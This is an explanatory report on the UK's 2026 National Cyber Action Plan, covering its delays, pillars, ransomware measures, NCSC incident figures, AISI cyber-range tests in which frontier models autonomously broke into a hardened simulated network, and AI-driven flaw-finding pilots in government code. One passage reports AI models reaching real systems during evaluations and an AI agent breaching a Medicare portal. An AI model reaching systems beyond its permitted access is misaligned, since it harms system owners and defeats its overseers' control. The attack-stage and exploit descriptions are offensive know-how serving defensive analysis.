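# The UK National Cyber Action Plan of 2026

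## What was announced in October 2026, and what the plan is

The National Cyber Action Plan is the British government's plan for the cyber security of the whole country, including businesses. It aims to protect the economy from hackers working for hostile states and from criminals seeking money, now that AI can find and exploit flaws in software faster than people can repair them. Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, is responsible for the plan and calls it "business-first". His reasoning, in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026), is that government can set standards, share intelligence and offer support, but cannot take the decisions that each organisation has to take for itself.

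The plan was still unpublished on 6 December 2026. Three days earlier, the government had revealed some of its contents in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release about ransomware, which is malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. In the same release, the government promised that Jarvis would launch the plan "next week". Until he does, the only sources on the plan are that release, ministers' speeches and answers in Parliament, and what unnamed people have told journalists. These sources are not equally reliable, and readers can easily mistake measures that ministers announced separately for parts of the plan.

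The National Cyber Action Plan is separate from the similarly named *Government* Cyber Action Plan, which covers only government and the public sector. Digital government minister Ian Murray announced the government plan on 6 January 2026 in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

### The speech of 12 October

AI minister Kanishka Narayan spoke about AI risk in general at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026. His speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), is commonly misread as launching the National Cyber Action Plan, or at least setting out its contents, but it did neither. He used the factory inspectorate of 1833, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills, to argue that laws achieve little when the state lacks the expertise to enforce them. He said little about the plan itself. *UK Government Announces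 Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports him saying that the plan would come "soon" and that Jarvis would lead a cross-government programme against cyber attacks, including attacks that use AI.

Narayan's written statement to Parliament on the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), gave little more detail. He told MPs that the Security Minister would use the plan to outline the government's approach to cyber security "for the age of AI", with "a national call to action for all organisations and businesses". The statement gave no publication date or budget and listed no measures that the plan would contain.

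What he did announce that day was this:

- The government will extend a programme that uses frontier AI (the most capable general AI models available at a given time) to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems, a vulnerability being a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use.
- Officials are working out how to respond when AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human supervision, cause serious harm.
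- Ministers are considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the bill before Parliament that updates the 2018 cyber rules for essential and digital services, so that it deals better with AI-driven attacks and with loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and oversight.
- The government will explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help with AI verification, which means checking independently what developers claim about how they built and tested their systems.

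Two public bodies will do much of the work on AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on cyber attacks and helps handle them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Narayan also confirmed that AISI's scientists were testing the newest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with the developers and the US government over access.

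Only the work on government systems extends something that already exists. The other measures are intentions, some closer to a decision than others. News coverage made some of them sound firmer than they were. Muncaster wrote that there "will" be amendments to the Bill, whereas Narayan told Parliament that the government was "considering how the regime can be strengthened". In the Cabinet Office's press release that day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers likewise said they would "explore" strengthening parts of the Bill, and would settle the detail with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry it out. Where the accounts differ, the statement to Parliament is the safer guide to what the government committed to.

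Some of this may well appear in the plan, but the government has not said so. This is a guess based on ministers' roles. Narayan said that he, Jarvis and the cyber minister would jointly lead the work on government systems, so the Security Minister is already involved in it.

### From strategy to action plan

The document began as a successor to the National Cyber Strategy 2022, which took "cyber power" as its theme and tried to cover both defence and offensive cyber, the state's own hacking of its adversaries. *Perspectives on the Next UK National Cyber Strategy* (2025), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, collects the views of six experts. One of them, Conrad Prince, thought the 2022 approach was a distraction and wanted the next strategy to concentrate on security and resilience, leaving offensive operations to a separate framework.

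The successor has taken a good deal longer than ministers promised:

- 7 May 2025: Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, promised a new National Cyber Strategy "later this year". McFadden (2025), in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, was speaking just after serious cyber incidents at Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods.
- 4 December 2025: Jarvis told the House of Commons that the government would publish a "business-first national cyber action plan" in spring, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. He added that officials had already consulted over 400 interested parties.
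- 5 March 2026: Jarvis still promised the plan "in the spring", as Hansard records.
- 22 April 2026: At CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference, Jarvis moved the date to "this summer". The industry had expected him to publish the plan at the conference itself, according to the trade association techUK's *Government reinforces its message that there’s no excuse for failing to address* (2026).
- Early July 2026: The government intended to publish on a Monday, but postponed the launch after Prime Minister Keir Starmer resigned. The account comes from unnamed sources in The Record's *Launch of UK's National Cyber Action Plan delayed amid Labour leadership crisis* (2026), a report on a cyber security news site.
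- 12 October 2026: Narayan said "soon".
- Mid-November 2026: Officials missed another target. Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reported this for The Record on 26 November and gave the new date as 9 December, again from unnamed sources.
- 3 December 2026: The Cabinet Office promised the plan "later this month" at the top of its release and "next week" at the end.

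The last two entries are consistent. The government's release did not specify a day, but the week after 3 December begins on the 7th, so The Record's date falls within the government's timeframe.

The Record reported that the name changed from "strategy" to "action plan" before April 2026. Hansard shows that the new name was in use by 4 December 2025, when Jarvis gave MPs the new title and the later deadline of spring in one sentence. McFadden's original deadline was still a few weeks away.

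The new title could reflect a change in substance. Martin explained that the plan is meant to set out how and when the government will do particular things, whereas a strategy would describe only the general approach. His sources said the critical details would be in the implementation schedule, so readers can test the distinction by checking whether the published text includes dates.

The July postponement probably affected the plan's contents more than the others did. The text had been close to publication under Starmer, but Andy Burnham became prime minister later that month. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, judged that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government within days. A Budget in October then brought new spending decisions. Nobody outside government can tell how much of the earlier text survived. The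 cause of the November delay is unclear. A government spokesperson declined to discuss the timing with Martin, and a member of a House of Lords committee on resilience called the absence of a plan "serious".

### Threat, resilience and growth

In his April speech, Jarvis said the plan would show how the government would tackle the growing threat, strengthen the country's collective resilience and help its cyber security industry grow. Six days later he stated the same aims more precisely in a written answer to an MP, *Cybersecurity* (Jarvis, 2026), which remains the clearest official wording of what people now call the three pillars.

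Threat concerns the attackers. The government wants to "sharpen" its tools against the most capable of them.

Resilience is how well organisations keep intruders out and how quickly they recover when an attack succeeds. In April, Jarvis spoke of "incentivising businesses to invest in their own cyber security", which suggests encouragement and perhaps money, but not compulsion. By December the government had gone further, and it now intends to require medium and large businesses to report ransomware attacks. It also intends to ban public bodies and the operators of critical national infrastructure (the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water, health and transport) from paying ransoms.

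The growth pillar covers the companies that sell cyber security. In 2025 McFadden said the sector had more than 2,000 British firms, an estimated 67,000 jobs and revenue above £13 billion. He compared the opportunity to the one Lloyd's of London found in insuring the world's ships. He built his speech on "threats, security and growth", so the framework is older than the action plan, and it stayed almost the same when the title changed.

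The three aims are official, but the layout of the document is less certain. techUK referred to three "core pillars" after hearing Jarvis in April. Martin wrote in November that his news organisation "understands" the pillars will be named Threat, Growth and Resilience, but noted that the government had not officially disclosed the plan's contents. The government has also not assigned each measure to a pillar, and some would fit under more than one. A ban on ransom payments, for example, counters the threat by cutting attackers' income, but it does so by restricting what victims can do.

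### Near, mid and far

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, divides the problem differently, into "near, mid and far spaces", according to whose computers are involved.

The near space is the target's own systems. The mid space is the cloud services, software and telecommunications networks that attackers and defenders both use. The far space is the attackers' own territory, their "home turf". Horne gave the fullest account of this in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute on 17 June 2026, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026).

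If a gang wants to extort money from a hospital, British agencies and their allies can act against it in the far space. They can gather intelligence on the gang, sanction its members, have police pursue them, or break into the gang's machines and disrupt them. In the mid space, a cloud company can shut down the server the gang rents, and an internet provider can block the link in the gang's emails. In the near space, the hospital has to know where it is exposed, defend those places and be ready to respond when someone gets in anyway. Horne wants all of this at once, and calls it a "full court press", a basketball term for defending over the whole length of the court. Martin reported in *UK cyber chief urges ‘full court press’ to counter rising cyber threats* that Horne told the RSA Conference, a gathering of the security industry, "No one action will solve it."

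The scheme adds most to the usual advice in the mid space, because one repair at a large cloud provider protects every customer at once, whereas companies can harden only their own systems. Jarvis told the Commons, according to Hansard, that BT and the NCSC had together blocked almost a billion attempts to reach malicious content in six months. That figure gives some evidence of the possible scale, but it counts attempts to open bad links, many of them presumably repeats, rather than attacks prevented. The difficulty is that most of this infrastructure is "in private hands", as Horne acknowledged in the passages that The Record quoted, and he spoke of partnership with the providers. The published text could settle whether providers will be asked to do anything they would not do voluntarily.

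How closely the plan follows Horne is known only from reports. In July, The Record reported that people familiar with the plan expected his three spaces to shape its "structure". By late November, Martin described them as shaping "the areas it focuses on", a looser claim. The plan could use both the spaces and the pillars, since the pillars group measures by purpose and the spaces group them by where they take effect. Growth is not part of Horne's scheme. If the plan gives the far space a substantial part, it will again include offensive operations, which Prince hoped to see removed.

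### Which measures belong to the plan

A measure counts as *confirmed* here if the government has said publicly that it will be in the National Cyber Action Plan. It counts as *accompanying* if ministers announced it in the October speech or the autumn Budget without saying it is part of the plan, and as *reported* if its only sources are unnamed.

The ransomware measures have been confirmed but are not yet in force. Parliament must first pass the forthcoming National Security Bill (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

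Cyber Shield, the government programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks on national networks, counts as accompanying the plan rather than part of it. It is the hardest measure to classify because its subject would fit the plan well. In April, Jarvis first described the help for smaller firms and the Cyber Resilience Pledge, a voluntary promise by companies to improve their security, and said that the plan would give the details of "all this action". He turned to AI-powered national defence only after that, and promised a "formal agenda in due course" for it. The December release also treated Cyber Shield as part of the Budget package on which the ransomware measures build. The rest of the Budget's AI defence money counts as accompanying too. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported the funding on 26 October. The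 £130 million in that title matches the sum of the amounts for Cyber Shield and the NCSC's new vulnerability centre.

| Status | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure | Cabinet Office, 3 December |
| Confirmed | Compulsory ransomware reports from medium and large organisations | Cabinet Office, 3 December |
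| Confirmed | £90 million to strengthen cyber resilience, with help for small and medium-sized businesses | Jarvis, 22 April |
| Confirmed | Cyber Resilience Pledge | Jarvis, 22 April |
| Confirmed | "National call to action" for all organisations | Narayan, 12 October |
| Accompanying | Wider use of frontier AI on government systems; preparation for incidents with AI agents; possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill; AI verification | Narayan, 12 October |
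| Accompanying | First phase of Cyber Shield (£60 million); AI vulnerability centre at the NCSC (£70 million) | Budget, from Martin |
| Accompanying | National Agentic Security Unit, for threats from AI agents that act autonomously (£40 million); AISI funding (£120 million over four years) | Budget, from Martin |
| Accompanying | AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester | Budget, from Cabinet Office |
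| Accompanying | Consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches | Budget, from Martin |
| Reported | Focus on the near, mid and far spaces; an implementation schedule with the critical details; publication on 9 December | Unnamed sources, from Martin |

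## The attacks the plan is meant to withstand

Most attacks on British organisations follow a sequence that criminals and spies used long before AI. An attacker finds a flaw, writes or obtains code to exploit it, gets in, spreads through the network, and then steals data or locks it. AI can speed up every step, some more than others. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in autumn 2026 used old methods, only faster and more cheaply. That may change, because AISI has since found that the best models can also devise their own techniques.

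### How an attack runs

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. There are seven in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by an American consultancy, running from reconnaissance to control of the victim's network. They fit into five steps. Suppose that a ransomware gang is attacking a manufacturer:

1. The gang looks for a flaw. It scans every machine that the manufacturer has connected to the internet, hoping for a missing update or a weak login. A more capable gang might look for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. AI agents make the scanning cheap and thorough, and they are getting better at finding zero-days.
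2. It writes an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to make the machine do what the gang wants. For an old flaw, the gang can often download one. A new flaw used to require a specialist, so this is probably where AI saves the most skilled labour.
3. It gets in. The exploit is one route. Others are stolen passwords and phishing, which means tricking staff into giving access. AI can write a different, convincing message for each employee, but it adds little if the gang already has a password that works.
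4. It spreads. The first machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the gang searches it for passwords to other machines, and keeps going until it has an administrator's rights over the whole network. Most attempts fail, which is why this used to take a patient expert. An AI agent can try every route and adjust after each failure.
5. It steals the data, locks it, or both, and demands money. AI probably matters least here, since ransomware already encrypts files automatically. It could help the gang pick the most damaging documents out of millions.

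The third step usually takes one of a few forms. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote-access services, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

The best numbers on how well AI models find zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Irregular had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol look for such flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, "Elite".

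### Why repair time matters more

A patch is an update that repairs a flaw, and publishing one has an awkward side effect. Attackers can compare the old version of the software with the new one, see what changed, and write an exploit to use on everyone who has not installed the update. Each customer is then in danger from the day the exploit works until the day it installs the patch. The numbers in this timeline are invented, but they show the problem:

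- Day 0: The supplier publishes the patch.
- Day 1: An attacker who uses AI has a working exploit.
- Day 14: The manufacturer installs the patch.
- Day 30: An attacker who works by hand has a working exploit.

The manufacturer's two-week patching routine was safe only because attackers working by hand took a month to exploit a flaw, which made them 16 days too late. An attacker who uses AI to do it in one day has 13 days to get in, and would still have six if the manufacturer halved its repair time to seven days. On 1 December the NCSC asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported. A zero-day is worse, because customers have nothing to install until the supplier learns of the flaw and writes a patch.

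AI also helps suppliers find flaws before attackers do. Horne said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Those patches protect only the customers who install them, and installation is the slow part because an organisation may have to test an update and stop its machines to apply it.

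Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep pace (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC's annual review is more hopeful about the long run because defenders own the systems and can change them. The two views are compatible only if defenders make those changes.

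### What the NCSC has counted

The NCSC (2026) published its Annual Review 2026 on 3 November, covering the year to 31 August. The new totals come from Constantin and the previous year's from Infosecurity Magazine.

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents that needed NCSC support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
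| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, an incident is nationally significant if it causes sustained disruption to essential services or affects national security.

These figures do not fit the story of a steadily worsening threat. The most serious category fell by more than half, to below the 89 incidents of the year to August 2024. It would be a mistake to conclude that the danger had passed: the NCSC can count only what it hears about, it decides which cases to support, and 2025 may simply have been an unusually bad year. But anyone who wants to argue that severe attacks are already multiplying needs other evidence than this review. (The compulsory ransomware reports confirmed for the plan should eventually make such counts more complete.)

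Press reports disagree about the separate count for critical national infrastructure. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure and its suppliers in the twelve months to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. Computer Weekly's headline, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), gives a much shorter period and attributes all of the attacks to states. The twelve-month period is more consistent with the annual total of 337 supported incidents.

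The annual review describes an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blamed on a unit of Russia's FSB security service. The attack failed, but the NCSC said it could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded.

### The two-year warning and the autumn rise

When Horne launched the review, he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. The NCSC judged that attackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. This is narrower than its headline, which said that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. British intelligence analysts normally use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

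That is a confident forecast of a fairly modest event. One attack on one operator would fulfil it, even without a power cut, and the malware might need AI for only part of its work. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that the NCSC thinks criminals and spies will mostly use AI to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale, and less to run whole attacks autonomously. Horne explained that AI exposes weaknesses organisations have tolerated for years, and he blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap".

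At that point officials could show a surge in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation. Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributed the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models run hacking tools. Developers built these frameworks for authorised security testing, but attackers now combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Artex attracted the most attention, and attackers had reportedly used it against the European Commission a month earlier.

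The NCSC's evidence for the rise is incident reports from organisations in several sectors, and neither Martin nor Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, gives a count. Without one, the rise cannot be compared with the annual totals, which stop on 31 August, just before it began. Some attacks caused downtime, and in others the attackers kept access for later use.

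The announcement can be reconciled with the earlier statement because the autumn attackers exploited only old weaknesses, not the newly discovered flaws. Their tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. It also noted that the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, at least until someone designs a stealthier one.

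This is only partly encouraging, because the advice is years old and many organisations have not followed it. Even state-backed hackers often get in through flaws that already have a patch. There used to be a fair chance that nobody would notice an old, unpatched server, but cheap AI agents are making that less likely.

### What AISI's tests show

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. Mythos Preview succeeded in only three of ten attempts at a 32-step simulated corporate attack that AISI reported on that spring, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two, according to infosecge's *The AI cyber race* (2026), an anonymous blog.

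The newest range is much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate parts of the network, for corporate work, management and research, with endpoint protection on its machines and signed or encrypted internal traffic. A model began with one computer connected to the network and no login details. It had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research section's chief administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

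| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models came out between July and November 2026. Headlines about "five hours" refer to the fastest success, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50; the typical run took three times as long. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*), but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

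AISI gave the models only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A person attempting the same task would need specialist knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this kind of original research in its earlier ranges, and I think it is a more important result than the perfect scores.

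The test was also easier than a real attack. No security team was watching, so AISI did not learn whether a model could avoid detection or stay in a network once defenders responded. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. A router mistake let the models skip part of the "getting in" step by reaching protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

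AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary OpenAI customer should not get the same performance. I don't find that very reassuring, because anyone can download open-weight models and modify them, including their safeguards. These models are four to six months behind the frontier, according to AISI, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable ability during 2027.

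The NCSC interprets the results cautiously in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned against treating them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards.

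### Cheaper attacks and new ones

The autumn attacks and the Zero Energy result are evidence of two different threats. In the first, an AI agent finds an unpatched server. AI has made this old attack easier to carry out, but the old defence still works if someone applies it. In the second, a model devises its own route through a well-run network. The usual checklist may not be enough against this, and defenders have to notice the intruder and respond in time. By December 2026 Britain had seen many real attacks of the first kind, while the second had appeared mainly in tests.

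Some incidents are harder to classify because no human intended an attack. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and an AI agent also breached an Australian Medicare portal. These incidents were new because the attacker was an AI, though the techniques in the evaluation cases were mostly basic, such as reusing exposed credentials.

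The cryptography finding of December 2026 is more novel. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. The Record reported that the NCSC had confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but saw no immediate threat. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. A weakness in the mathematics can affect every product that relies on it, even if the programmers made no mistakes. Patching one supplier's software is therefore not enough, and organisations may have to replace the algorithm wherever they use it. The companies said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

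### What attacks cost

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for weeks in autumn 2025. The company reported about £196 million in direct costs, while the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that grades the severity of cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion. The two figures can both be right, because the larger one is a modelled estimate that includes losses at suppliers and dealers. The NCSC said the attack was partly why the national economy grew by only 0.1% in that quarter.

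For comparison, Slaughter and May cites an estimate that the ransomware attack on Marks & Spencer cost more than £300 million. Both attacks happened before the models that solved Zero Energy existed, so attackers could already do this much damage without those models.

Malicious cyber activity, with or without AI, costs UK organisations an estimated £14.7 billion a year. The NCSC took this figure from government research, and the Cabinet Office rounds it to "almost £15 billion" without explaining the method. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's figure for Jaguar Land Rover alone equals about an eighth of that total, but there is no good reason to assume that the two estimates used the same method.

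The Cabinet Office also said that attacks affected "a record 43% of UK companies in 2025". The percentage matches the 2025 edition of the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, in which businesses report whether they have noticed any breach or attack in the past twelve months. This includes phishing emails that nobody fell for, so the figure shows how common attempts are but almost nothing about how much harm they cause. The 2024 edition put the share at 50%, so "record" looks like a mistake.

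### Narayan's predictions

Narayan called a breach "likely, if not inevitable" in October 2026. On 3 November, he told a Bloomberg conference in London that one was "extremely likely" in both the public and private sectors. Stan (2026), in *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is ‘extremely likely’*, reported this as a prediction that a serious breach would happen soon, although his quoted words include neither "serious" nor a date.

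Taken literally, he was predicting something that already happens regularly. Even by the NCSC's strict standard, there were 80 nationally significant incidents in the most recent year with figures. If such incidents occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given fortnight would be about 95%. The prediction would be worth debating only if he meant something at least as serious as the Jaguar Land Rover incident, and the published counts are too coarse to estimate the probability of that.

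Narayan also claimed that neither government nor business is ready, and the evidence supports this, since attackers are still getting in through flaws that have patches. He cited extra funding for AISI, an accompanying measure, as part of the answer. That money will help the government learn what the next models can do, but it will not get servers patched.

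## Using frontier AI to find and fix flaws in government systems

British officials already use frontier AI to look for flaws in the government's own software. On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced an "urgent extension" of this work, which he called the frontier AI hardening programme. Hardening a system means removing its weaknesses before anyone attacks it. The extension accompanies the national plan, but it fits better with the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 because it covers only the public sector. It has more evidence behind it than anything else he announced that day, because officials had tested the method for months and have published some of the results.

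### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Programmers keep a service's code in a repository, a shared store that also records every change. Suppose a department uses an AI model to check the repository behind an online application form. The model might report that one page shows an applicant's records without checking who is asking. An engineer then has to confirm that the live service has this flaw, since another control may already block the request, and rank it against everything else waiting for repair. Somebody writes a fix, perhaps with a model's help, and a tester checks that the form still works. Applicants are safer only once the department installs the new version.

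False alarms can overwhelm this process early on. If a model proposes a hypothetical 400 flaws overnight and an engineer needs half an hour to check each one, the department has five weeks of checking to do before it repairs anything. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June 2026 case study from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, reports that agents produce suspected flaws far faster than people can check them, and that weak filtering leaves the work to "stretched security teams". Those teams may also have to write and test the repairs.

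Some real flaws have no available fix. If the maker of an old system no longer issues patches, the department can only protect it in other ways or replace it. Using AI to find more flaws in such a system strengthens the case for replacing it but does not in itself make it safer. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 28% of the public sector's IT estate in 2024 consisted of "risky legacy" systems, which are outdated, hard to update and at high risk of attack.

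Suppliers are another obstacle. If a contractor wrote the software and kept the source code, the department may need permission to analyse the code with an AI model, and will usually depend on the contractor to fix any flaws. How quickly the contractor fixes them depends largely on the contract.

The NCSC has told organisations not to rush into using AI to scan for vulnerabilities. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, it advises them to ask first what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it, and says they will still need patching, human expertise and a record of the systems they own. When the AI Security Institute used frontier models to check its own cloud systems, the models found mistakes in the set-up, but the results were more conclusive when engineers had built a proper automated test or worked alongside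 the model.

### The hackathons

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, then a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran the first trial that the government described in detail. It held weekly hackathons with help from specialists at the NCSC and AISI. For a month, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan public repositories.

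The British government publishes new code by default. This public code was the easy place to start because departments had already checked it carefully before publication and could send it to AI companies with little further review. Attackers can read it too. The government guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* says that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, but still treats closed code as an exception that departments must justify.

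The centre gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. Three of the designs were quite different:

- One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each of which challenged the work of the one before. In one case, the agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line and dealt with the remaining false alarms.
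- Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first and gave the results to a model as leads. Further stages tried to combine separate weaknesses into a route that an attacker could follow, and then tested whether the route was plausible.
- A third team turned an audit of hundreds of services into five "Skills", reusable sets of instructions for Anthropic's Claude, so that different people could check different repositories in the same way.

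The teams found 407 weaknesses. The worst would have let an attacker bypass a login, read private data or run code on somebody else's machine. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and the centre found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities", which goes further than the case study. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other controls against them. They patched the critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable, but the centre did not say how many of the 407 vulnerabilities this covered.

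Running the models cost £13,000 in tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge), or about £32 per finding. That excludes the salaries of everyone who built the tools, checked the output and repaired the code, which probably came to far more.

#### A comment that could run code

The flaws the teams were looking for included a critical one in a GitHub repository supporting "a key government digital service". GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. The repository used GitHub's automation, which runs a prepared series of commands whenever a chosen event occurs.

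Anyone can propose changes to public code on GitHub, so the site has protections that prevent unknown contributors' proposals from triggering the owner's automation. In this repository, however, the automation ran when someone posted a specially structured comment on a proposal, and the protections did not apply to comments. The automation copied text from the comment into the service's deployment settings, and a later step executed that text.

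A stranger could therefore type commands into a comment box and have the automation carry them out. The attacker might then have stolen the automation's access tokens and used them to tamper with proposed changes, approve further automated work or alter who counted as a trusted contributor.

The centre said AI models can trace weaknesses from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do. This example is weaker evidence for that claim than it seems, because security specialists have known about this kind of mistake for years and some ordinary scanners have rules for it. The flaw was worth finding, but finding it may not have required a frontier model.

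The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and that with a good design, many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well. In the same month, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the US government barred non-American users from Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. A British programme that can switch to a slightly weaker model is much less vulnerable to such a ban than one that depends on a particular American model, at least for this kind of work.

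### The two pilots

The numbers had grown by October, when Narayan told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used AI to "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories across 18 departments. He said the pilots had also helped organisations detect advanced threats, but gave no figures. The trade publication ADS Advance calls the work Project Dromos (Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*).

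| | Hackathons (June) | Two pilots (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 407 | 1,352 |
| Organisations | 9 | 18 |
| Repositories | Not stated | 548 |
| Average per organisation | 45 | 75 |
| Average per repository | – | 2.5 |

The two columns probably overlap. The coordination centre described the hackathons as a pilot and promised a second phase with more departments, more models and non-public code. In October the Cabinet Office linked its account of the two pilots to the hackathon case study. If the larger total of 1,352 includes the 407 hackathon findings, the rest of the work produced 945, and adding the two totals would count the hackathon findings twice.

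The average of 2.5 flaws per repository does not show how the flaws are distributed. Most repositories might have two or three minor flaws each, or most might have none while a few have dozens. The total also counts a flaw that exposes everyone's records the same as a missing setting on an unused page. As Chapman points out, the government has not published a breakdown by severity or department.

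It is also unclear how many of the 1,352 vulnerabilities were real. The Cabinet Office called them "potential" vulnerabilities, but Narayan omitted that qualification when telling Parliament about them. The number of suspected flaws that engineers rejected would show how much checking was needed to find each real one. "Address" could mean either that a department repaired the code or that it decided an existing control was good enough.

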